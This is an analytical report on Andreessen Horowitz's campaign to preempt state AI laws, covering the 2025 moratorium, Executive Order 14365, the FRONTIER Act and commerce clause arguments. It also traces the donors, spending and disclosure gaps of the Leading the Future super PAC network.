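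The firm has a better reason to worry about what California might do next. The legislature found in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that it may then need to pass more laws. The state's technology department must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine who the law covers. Congress could limit all of this, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

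## Attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Andreessen Horowitz asked Congress to take charge of regulating AI model development in February 2025, before any state had a frontier safety law. Over the next two years, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried to displace state AI laws through a budget bill, the annual defense bill and an executive order. A bipartisan House bill followed in 2026. None of these efforts had produced a federal statute by early December 2026, and the midterm elections have made a statute that suits the firm much less likely.

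### The ten-year moratorium

In a February 2025 post, Perault raised the idea of a temporary moratorium, which came from a report by a bipartisan House task force on AI. He thought it could prevent lasting harm to competition. In May, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, suggested a moratorium at a hearing, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The same month, the House passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium, by a single vote.

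The budget bill was attractive because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. But Senate rules require every provision of such a bill to concern federal money, so the Senate version denied $500 million in new broadband funding to states that did not comply with the moratorium. A state that accepted any of the new money risked forfeiting its whole share of a $42.5 billion broadband fund and having its AI laws invalidated, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) noted that Tennessee might have had to stop enforcing its laws on AI-generated deepfakes and AI in education.

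The moratorium would have exempted laws that apply to everyone. A state could still have used its ordinary fraud statute against someone who committed fraud with a chatbot, but a new statute that covered only AI fraud would have been at risk. The firm's own principle would allow both statutes. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a 2026 podcast with Collin McCune, Perault admitted that the firm's view was "not exactly in line with the moratorium".

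The firm supported the provision anyway. Andreessen shared posts in favor of it while Republicans were deciding whether to keep it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. McCune still called it "the right thing to do" in 2026. Obsolete, which opposed the provision, named the firm and Meta as the most aggressive actors in the AI lobby. None of this shows that the firm helped write the provision.

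Congress probably had the power to pass a moratorium on state AI laws. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, the appellate lawyer Allon Kedem said that Congress can displace state laws on a subject without regulating that subject. Another panelist, William Jay, added that Congress may forbid states to pass certain laws but may not order them to pass others. Jay thought a blanket moratorium might still face challenges where it reached matters that states have always controlled, such as whether a doctor who relies on AI for a diagnosis commits malpractice.

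The moratorium failed because of opposition from the states, much of it Republican. State legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also asked senators to remove it.

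Cruz tried to save the moratorium through a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about state laws on child safety and privacy. They agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, replied that the compromise would give technology companies a new shield against lawsuits. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in an amendment to strip the moratorium out. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

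The margin overstates how many senators object to preemption, because voting to keep the moratorium would have achieved nothing once the deal had collapsed. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, blamed its failure on the changes drafters had made to fit the budget rules, and warned that Cruz had already promised to try again. McCune, who supported the moratorium, said it "almost got done". Both accounts probably overstate the importance of the drafting, since Republican governors wanted to keep their power to regulate AI and a better draft would still have taken it away.

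### The defense bill and the executive order

Cruz included preemption in a legislative framework he released in September 2025. By November 17, House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that defense bill every year, so it attracts measures that could not pass alone. Trump backed the idea on social media on November 18, according to the Center for American Progress. Andreessen wrote on X that month, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer". Congress left preemption out of the final bill.

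By then a draft White House executive order was circulating, and Trump signed it as Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband grants left over after paying to build networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes these terms.

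Bloomberg reported that the firm helped influence the administration on what should go into the order, according to the Revolving Door Project, though that claim doesn't identify which passages came from the firm. The plan for the task force also resembles a paper the firm had published in September on constitutional limits to state AI laws, a likeness Transformer pointed out, according to Tech Policy Press' *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. The resemblance is weaker evidence, because the paper's legal argument did not originate with the firm and government lawyers could have found it elsewhere.

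The firm's allies were working on the same argument that autumn. On December 2, the law firm Arnold & Porter sent a memorandum to the American Innovators Network, an advocacy group that Andreessen Horowitz belongs to and backs. The memorandum, *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), explained the doctrine and how it might apply to state AI laws. It was sent nine days before the order, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

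The order's force depends on lawsuits and on states' fear of losing money. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over it, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia separately objected to the federal effort. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to ban state AI regulation.

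Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening its AI law under federal pressure. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of AI to guard against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI, in which Andreessen Horowitz has a stake, sued over the law, and so did the Justice Department. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires notices. EPIC complained that the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had wanted to amend the original law since signing it and had supported the federal moratorium, and the legislature had already postponed the law's start.

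In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC cannot preempt state law. Kedem's account of preemption suggests that the FTC's theory is difficult to defend, because a state law has to conflict with an actual federal law, and Congress has not passed one on AI discrimination.

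### The White House framework and the bipartisan bills

The White House published a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. The administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to create a "minimally burdensome national standard", while leaving states their traditional police powers and control over zoning. The framework's other recommendations covered children, communities, copyright and censorship, which the administration called the four C's.

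The framework was close to the firm's own program. Perault praised it for preempting rules on development more than rules on harmful use, and for making few proposals of its own on development. McCune credited several officials by name, including Sriram Krishnan, "our former colleague". These comments show that the firm approved of the framework but are not evidence that it wrote any of it.

McCune said Democrats in Congress wanted more detail, wanted safety disclosures like those in California's SB 53, and disliked anything Trump did. Perault said the firm would strongly oppose the disclosures, the safety concession Democrats most wanted, because they would handicap startups. The firm suggested other concessions, such as more money for civil rights enforcement, a children's online safety bill, and permanent legal status for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal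 office that tests AI models.

Perault also explained that the firm uses "licensing" to mean any rule that a model must reach a certain score on a government test before release. The firm objects to voluntary certification too if companies that pass get protection from lawsuits, since small companies might find the process harder and miss out on that protection. This worry about competition is coherent, but the firm's position leaves almost no way for a safety test to affect whether a model is released.

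On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, the draft would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. The ban would then lapse unless Congress renewed it, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

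Unlike the moratorium, the draft replaced the state duties with federal ones. Developers that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and risk assessments. Licensed auditors would check every six months whether developers were following their plans. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and CAISI would receive $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For OpenAI, the draft would therefore have been stricter than California's SB 53, which has the same revenue threshold but requires no audits and has fines that do not grow by the day.

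The sponsors then split the draft, because as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a recombined package.

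Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that deploy AI, their protections for minors and control of their own purchasing. On November 19, after the elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only weaker state laws, an approach called floor preemption.

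If the federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, the July text would prevent a state from requiring a report within 24 hours. Trahan's revision would treat the federal deadline as a minimum standard and let states set stricter ones, so a company selling nationwide would have to meet the strictest state's deadline as well as the federal one.

The firm's known positions give it reasons both to support and to oppose the July bill. The bill separates AI development from use, as the firm does, and the American Innovators Network paid lobbyists $10,000 in early 2026 to push for preemption. But the bill relies on audits, which Perault had listed among the paperwork that burdens startups. His objection is weak here, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford an auditor.

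Republican state legislators still object. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, criticized the three-year preemption at a conference on December 1. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states, a division similar to the firm's. But his bill, which he withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to bring back, would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

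The industry bases its case for a single standard on cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The association also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, out of 1,134 bills.

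### The firm's lobbyists and its people in government

Andreessen Horowitz spent an average of about $2.1 million a year on federal lobbying from 2023 through 2025. It spent $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of about $2.6 million a year. These sums cover crypto and other issues as well as AI. The Revolving Door Project lists $385,000 in payments to five outside lobbying firms in that quarter. A company's reported total normally includes such payments, so the $385,000 is probably part of the $660,000.

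These amounts are a poor measure of the firm's access. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports, citing current and former aides, that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides regularly call McCune before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that could affect AI companies. A former White House official told Bloomberg that McCune had veto power over AI proposals. Several aides described the calls, which is fairly good evidence that they happen. The veto claim is much weaker because it comes from one unnamed person, and no lobbyist formally has that power.

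The firm has also been adding to McCune's team in Washington. In January 2025 it hired Josh Arnold, a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Cynthia Lummis, as a government affairs partner.

Several people have moved from the firm into the administration. Krishnan, a general partner for four years, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until June 2026. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, said Krishnan would keep advising from outside. Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow at the firm, was acting chief AI officer at the Department of Health and Human Services before he joined OpenAI in March 2026. Scott Kupor runs the federal personnel office and has less to do with AI law.

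Andreessen joined the science council in March 2026. The council only advises, but the Revolving Door Project argues that membership lets him make the industry's case directly to the president. He does seem to have that opportunity, but his seat can hardly explain the executive order or the White House framework, since both came out before or during the month he joined.

The watchdog also connects the firm's lobbying of the health department to a rule change the department proposed in December 2025. The proposal would drop a requirement that makers of health software disclose how they develop and test their AI tools. The sequence suggests a link, but the administration was cutting such rules across the government, and the lobbying record does not show what the firm asked for.

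### What the Democratic majorities change

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the federal efforts still open in early December 2026.

| Effort | What it would do to state AI laws | New federal duties for developers | Status |
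|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Challenge them in court and withhold some broadband money | None | In force, with no court ruling yet on the task force's arguments |
| FTC policy statement | Treat conflicting ones as preempted | None | Proposal |
| White House framework | Preempt those that impose undue burdens | Few | Recommendation to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bar new duties for developers in three areas | Safety plans, incident reports and outside review | Not passed |
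| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Preempt only weaker ones | As in July, with more incident reporting and new rules for AI systems that help build their successors | Summary published, full text not released |

Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. The defense bill is no longer an obvious route, since the AI provisions lawmakers were discussing for it in November concerned chip exports to China.

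Democrats can now stop any preemption bill in either chamber, and Cantwell, who helped remove the moratorium, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. But a bill setting a federal floor would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members, assuming every Democrat voted for it.

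In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the threat of a veto as an opening for a light federal law that both parties could accept. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that preemption by Congress will become far less likely and that gridlock could last until the 2028 elections. Gridlock would leave the state laws in place, and more could follow because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

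### The argument that the Constitution already limits state laws

The firm cannot override state AI laws through Congress for now, so its best remaining option is the courts. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argued that many state AI bills could be unconstitutional even if Congress never acts. This was the September paper that Transformer compared with the draft order.

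Their argument relies on a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Since the early 1800s, courts have inferred from this power an unwritten limit on the states, reasoning that the framers wanted one national market. The limit is "dormant" because it applies even when Congress has passed no law.

The doctrine's firmest rule bars states from discriminating against other states' businesses. New Jersey could not close its landfills to out-of-state garbage, and Hawaii could not give tax breaks only to liquor made from Hawaiian produce. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that this rule is of limited use, because few AI bills single out companies from other states. California's SB 53, for example, falls most heavily on companies based in California.

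A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail the balancing test from the Supreme Court's 1970 decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church*. Under *Pike*, a court strikes down a law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina gave the example of Iowa's ban on 65-foot trailers, which were standard in neighboring states. Trucking companies had to go around Iowa or move their goods onto smaller trucks at the border. The longer trailers were no more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed. The Court struck down the ban because it saw a heavy burden with no clear benefit.

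*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. Producers estimated that compliance would raise costs by 9.2 percent, or $290 million to $348 million in total. The Court upheld the law 5 to 4 but split over the reasons. Six justices wanted to keep *Pike* balancing, while three would have abandoned it because they thought judges have no legal way to weigh money against a state's moral values.

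Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority found the burden on commerce insufficient. But Mezzina said only four justices accepted that a law imposes no real burden if producers can change their methods to comply, and five disagreed. Those four justices' view may still be binding under a rule for deciding which opinion controls when the justices are divided, and a lower-court judge could reasonably decide either way. The firm's paper also overstates the dissent by describing the four dissenters as ready to invalidate the law, when they would have sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider.

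*Ross* also narrowed an older principle that states may not regulate conduct outside their borders. A law is not invalid merely because it affects other states, as the pork law affected farms in Iowa and North Carolina. Mezzina thought the principle might still forbid a state to regulate outside conduct directly. California may ban the sale of certain pork, but a California law against raising pigs a certain way in Iowa would be harder to defend. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales between companies in other states.

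### Testing a state rule on model development

The wording of a state's rule could matter as much as what it requires. Suppose a company trains a large model in Seattle. A New York law that forbids anyone to offer a frontier model to New Yorkers without testing it and publishing a safety plan regulates a sale in New York, much as California regulated the sale of pork. But a New York law that forbids the company to release the model anywhere until it has filed the plan governs what happens in Seattle and every other state. Jay found provisions of the second kind in more than one recent state law and thought they raised a real problem even where they required little paperwork.

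A law may also not specify where it applies. Perault and Ramaswamy warned that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, could make a developer in Washington State liable even if it did no business in California. Kedem addressed this kind of worry in the firm's own explainer, where he said that a court may read such a law as covering only products that a company sells or deploys in the state, to avoid striking it down. Kedem is a partner at Arnold & Porter, which wrote the memorandum for the firm's allies, so his caution carries some weight.

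Open models are the firm's best argument that AI differs from pork. A pork producer can keep a separate herd for California or stop selling there. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot control where others use them, and a license that excludes New York would be easy to ignore. If New York held the developer responsible whenever someone deployed its model in the state, the developer could avoid the law only by not publishing the weights. A legislature could fix this by covering only developers that themselves offer their models in the state, but open models would then escape most of the law.

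The *Pike* test is harder for the firm to win. If the testing and the safety plan cost each of ten developers $10 million a year, the total of $100 million would be about a third of the burden in *Ross*, where the challengers lost. The court would have to weigh that burden against the value of a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Mezzina said judges look for cases in which the burden is severe or the benefit is speculative, and the firm would surely call this benefit speculative. A state could answer that preventing mass deaths is worth a great deal even if they are unlikely.

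Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that safety laws can make products worse, because a small developer might neglect routine problems while writing reports about catastrophes. The dissenters in *Ross* took seriously a similar concern, that the pork law might harm pigs. But the thresholds in frontier laws exempt nearly all small developers. The paper also cites an estimate that AB 1018 could cost local agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Californians would bear that cost, which their own legislature can weigh, and it would not add to the burden on other states.

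The firm's main scholarly ally is Kevin Frazier, who studies AI and law at the University of Texas and has been a guest on a16z's policy podcast. He argued on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog that *Ross* does not permit many pending state AI bills, because they would let one state's voters govern people who have no vote there. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) makes a broader version of his case that also draws on other parts of the Constitution.

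Other scholars doubt the extraterritoriality doctrine that Frazier relies on. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, he himself cited Ruth Mason and Michael Knoll on these doubts, and Mark Rosen for a contrary view of how far states may regulate beyond their borders. One reason for doubt is that a transaction often has no single location, as when a seller in Iowa ships goods from Minnesota to a buyer in Maine. Training, hosting and using an AI model can involve even more places. By 2026 Ramaswamy and Perault also described the role of extraterritoriality as unsettled, and they focused more on asking for better evidence on costs and benefits.

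Even a successful challenge might change little for the largest companies. A court could rule that New York may not regulate models that nobody offers there, and leave the rest of the law in force. OpenAI and Google offer their models in New York, so they would still have to comply.

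## Leading the Future: founders, donors, committees and undisclosed money

Andreessen Horowitz has been trying to change who sits in Congress. On August 25, 2025, eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, the firm and several allies announced Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits with more than $100 million in funding. The allies were Greg Brockman, the president and co-founder of OpenAI; the AI search company Perplexity; the investor Ron Conway; and Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir.

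Andreessen and Horowitz have supplied about two thirds of the lead super PAC's disclosed funds. Its filings show its donors fairly clearly. It is much harder to find out which companies its affiliates pay, and harder still to find out who funds its nonprofit, Build American AI.

### The launch

The Wall Street Journal reported that the announcement followed talks between Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane took part in the first conversations "earlier in the year", so the idea may predate the moratorium's defeat. Transformer reported that he had handled much of Coinbase's political work. He had also helped launch Fairshake, the model for the new network.

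Two political operatives, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, run the network. Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist, once worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, both New York Democrats. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the Republican National Committee. With one leader from each party, the network could recruit and advise candidates in both parties.

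The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep people from AI's benefits, and the politicians who supported them. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Vlasto and Moffatt said they would be the "counterforce" to a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down. McCune wrote on the firm's behalf that without the right policies the country risked "ceding the future of AI".

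These aims are broad enough to cover almost any position on a particular bill. The network opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says it wants legislators who will pass a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Its actions give a better idea of which constraints it considers undue. Build American AI has run advertisements asking Congress for a national standard in place of state rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

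About 78 percent of the network's reported advertising money supported candidates instead of attacking them. One of those candidates was Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which includes safety rules for the largest developers but also limits on state law that fit the network's main goal. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to counter the network, therefore overstated the case in telling Reuters that the network's "sole purpose was to oppose candidates who stand up for regulation".

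### The quarrel with the White House

In October 2025 NBC News reported that the new super PAC had irked the White House, with the phrase "slap in the face" in the headline. It also reported that the super PAC's network planned to back AI-friendly candidates from both parties. That plan would understandably annoy a president who needed Republicans to hold Congress, especially since one of the network's two leaders had worked for Schumer.

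The disagreement was probably about party loyalty, because the two sides wanted much the same AI policy. At the launch, the network's position mostly matched David Sacks's, who was then the White House adviser on AI and crypto. Its donors also supported Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. In September 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. and another $25 million to Leading the Future, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave MAGA Inc. $12 million over the cycle.

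The quarrel did little visible damage to the firm. In December Trump signed the executive order against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that the firm praised. Leading the Future has reported no spending against Republicans.

Sacks, a Trump ally, backed a nonprofit separate from Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score legislators on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. A Republican who wanted lighter AI rules but disagreed with Trump could meet Leading the Future's standards and still score poorly with Innovation Council Action.

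### The donors

Six gifts account for all the outside money that the network's federal committees had reported by the autumn of 2026, apart from bank interest.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | Andreessen and Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | Leading the Future |
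| October 21, 2025 | Ron Conway | $500,000 | Think Big |
| By the end of 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | $250,000 | American Mission |
| February 11, 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz | $25 million | Leading the Future |

The lead committee raised $75.1 million from donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million of it, or 67 percent, and the Brockmans gave 33 percent. With Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts to the affiliates, the total is $75.85 million and Andreessen and Horowitz's share is 66 percent. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives a higher total, $80.8 million, but seems to double-count the $5 million that the lead committee passed to Think Big in 2025.

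The firm was more closely involved in these gifts than the donors' names suggest. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists the August payment as $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, at the firm's Menlo Park address, and attributes half to each founder. Federal rules treat a gift from a partnership as coming from its partners too, so the founders count as donors even though a company paid. The second $25 million apparently came from the same company, because a later complaint that used FEC data lists $50 million from it.

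The Brockmans gave under their own names, and OpenAI has said the gift was personal. OpenAI does not appear among Leading the Future's disclosed donors, though the press has often called the group an OpenAI super PAC. On the public record, Andreessen Horowitz has a stronger connection to the group than OpenAI does. A company at the firm's address donated, and the firm's head of government affairs took part in the early talks and publicly explained what the firm hoped to achieve.

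The lead committee apparently found no new large donor after February. Citation Needed put the committee's total at $75.1 million in late November, which equals the sum of the gifts in the table. That total would not include money that arrived in the last weeks before the election, because the committees did not have to report it until December 3.

### How the money moves

The lead committee collects the money, and its affiliates buy the advertisements. By the middle of 2026 it had sent each of its two main affiliates $20 million: $5 million in 2025, $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million in the second. After the last payments it had $31.5 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

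| Committee | Candidates it supports | From outside donors | From the lead committee by June 30, 2026 | Independent expenditures by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | None directly | $75.1 million | | None |
| Think Big | Democrats | $500,000 | $20 million | $18.5 million |
| American Mission | Republicans | $250,000 | $20 million | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Supporters of data centers | None reported | None reported | $2.5 million |

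The separation between these committees is mostly formal. Think Big and American Mission publish almost identical mission statements, each promising to back candidates of its own party with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision". Vlasto is Think Big's treasurer, and Britney Gonzalez is treasurer of both American Mission and Leading the Future.

In the first quarter of 2026, the lead committee sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor. American Mission Florida reports its spending to the state, so federal totals for the network's advertising don't include that spending.

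A new committee can advertise before voters can look up its donors, as Building the Future did. It began running advertisements in mid-October 2026 and spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Transformer's campaign finance tracker shows no receipts for the committee through September 30, and Citation Needed still listed none in late November. Voters could guess where the money came from only if they knew that the committee belonged to the network.

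The lead committee pools its donors' money, but the minimum amount of advertising the founders paid for can be calculated from the totals. Think Big and American Mission reported $34.8 million in independent expenditures, while donors other than Andreessen and Horowitz gave the network $25.85 million. Even if the committees spent all of that $25.85 million and the interest on the accounts first, the founders must have paid for more than $7 million of the advertising. If the committees spent each donor's money in proportion to the amount given, the founders paid for about $23 million.

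### The $125 million and $140 million totals

The network has announced much larger totals than its committees have reported. At the start of 2026 it put the total for its super PACs and nonprofits at $125 million, while NOTUS noted that the lead committee had reported $50.3 million, including interest. In April the network announced a total of more than $140 million.

| | End of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
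|---|---|---|
| Announced by the network | $125 million | Over $140 million |
| Donations in federal filings | $50.85 million | $75.85 million |
| Difference | About $74 million | At least $64 million |

Unpaid pledges probably explain part of the difference. The Brockmans had promised another $25 million for 2026. If the network counted that pledge in its April total, about $39 million remained unexplained. Counting both that pledge and the $25 million the founders paid in February would leave about $24 million of the end-of-2025 difference unexplained. The original figure of "more than $100 million" would also make sense if the founders and the Brockmans had each promised $50 million at the launch.

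Public records cannot show what accounts for the rest. It could be money for Build American AI or for state committees, or further pledges. The network's nonprofit could have raised tens of millions of dollars that nobody outside the network can confirm. The network could also have exaggerated, since looking rich helps a super PAC frighten its opponents.

A different error has produced a similar figure. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter election finance rules, told the FEC that a handful of investors had given the network over $125 million. Its donor list includes $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. This counts the same $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and again under its partners' names. Guardrails Alliance (2026) gives a total of $125.5 million, which is also too high by almost exactly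 $50 million.

The mistake is easy to miss because the result happens to match the total the network had announced. Scripps News also reported that $125 million was behind the super PAC. Federal filings support a figure of about $76 million for the whole network, given by a small number of people.

### Brockman's withdrawal

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that the Brockmans would not pay their second $25 million. Brockman told colleagues in an internal message that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for people there, according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, which quotes the Times. He wrote that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future declined to comment on the Times report.

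OpenAI employees seem to have been the main source of pressure. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), relaying internal messages published by Semafor, reports that engineers and researchers were angry about Brockman's support for the network. They warned that his support was hurting the company's reputation and could drive staff to competitors such as Anthropic. WIRED had already reported in February that some employees thought the donations were larger than the company's interests required.

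Politicians were also pressing Democrats to refuse the network's help. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said after the news that "the pressure is working". He may be partly right, but Brockman's message was about the effect on his own colleagues.

The withdrawal made Andreessen and Horowitz more important to the network. If the Brockmans had paid, the lead committee would have raised $100.1 million, and the founders and the Brockmans would each have supplied half. Instead the founders have given twice as much as the couple. The network now relies on the two men for two thirds of its money, so it has more reason to keep them satisfied.

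The money the Brockmans withheld made little difference to the 2026 elections. In October the network still had $34 million in cash, more than the withheld amount, so it could have spent far more on the general election than it did. The loss will matter more in the next cycle, when the network has to find another large donor or ask the firm's founders for more.

Moffatt and Vlasto run the organization, and no public document gives the founders a vote on which candidates it supports. A share of the money therefore does not prove control, although most organizations would listen carefully to a donor of $50 million.

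### The complaint about shell companies

On May 5, 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint accusing Think Big and American Mission of hiding whom they paid by sending nearly all their money through two shell companies. The complaint concerns the committees' suppliers, not their donors, and does not accuse Andreessen Horowitz or its founders of breaking the law.

Think Big had paid $6.5 million, 97 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, or 94 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the network. Summit Ridge's only other customer was American Mission Florida.

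The range of services also made Campaign Legal Center suspicious. Think Big reported paying Lantern for research, polling, television and print advertising, text messages, direct mail and several kinds of consulting. Political committees normally buy these from different specialists. The group's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* calls it "inconceivable" that companies so new and obscure could provide all these services, and concludes that they must be passing the work to established firms.

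Using subcontractors would not in itself be illegal. A committee must report the name and address of everyone it pays more than $200 in a year. But in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that a committee did not have to list the subcontractors of a genuine supplier. The FEC relied on the fact that Mondale's media company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract independently, and expected to have other clients.

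Lantern and Summit Ridge do badly on the last of these points. It is harder to judge whether they are independent of the committees, because Delaware does not publish the owners of such companies. If Vlasto, Moffatt or people who work for them turned out to own the companies, the Campaign Legal Center's case would be much stronger. If an unconnected consultant owned the companies and actually managed the advertising, the committees would have a reasonable defense.

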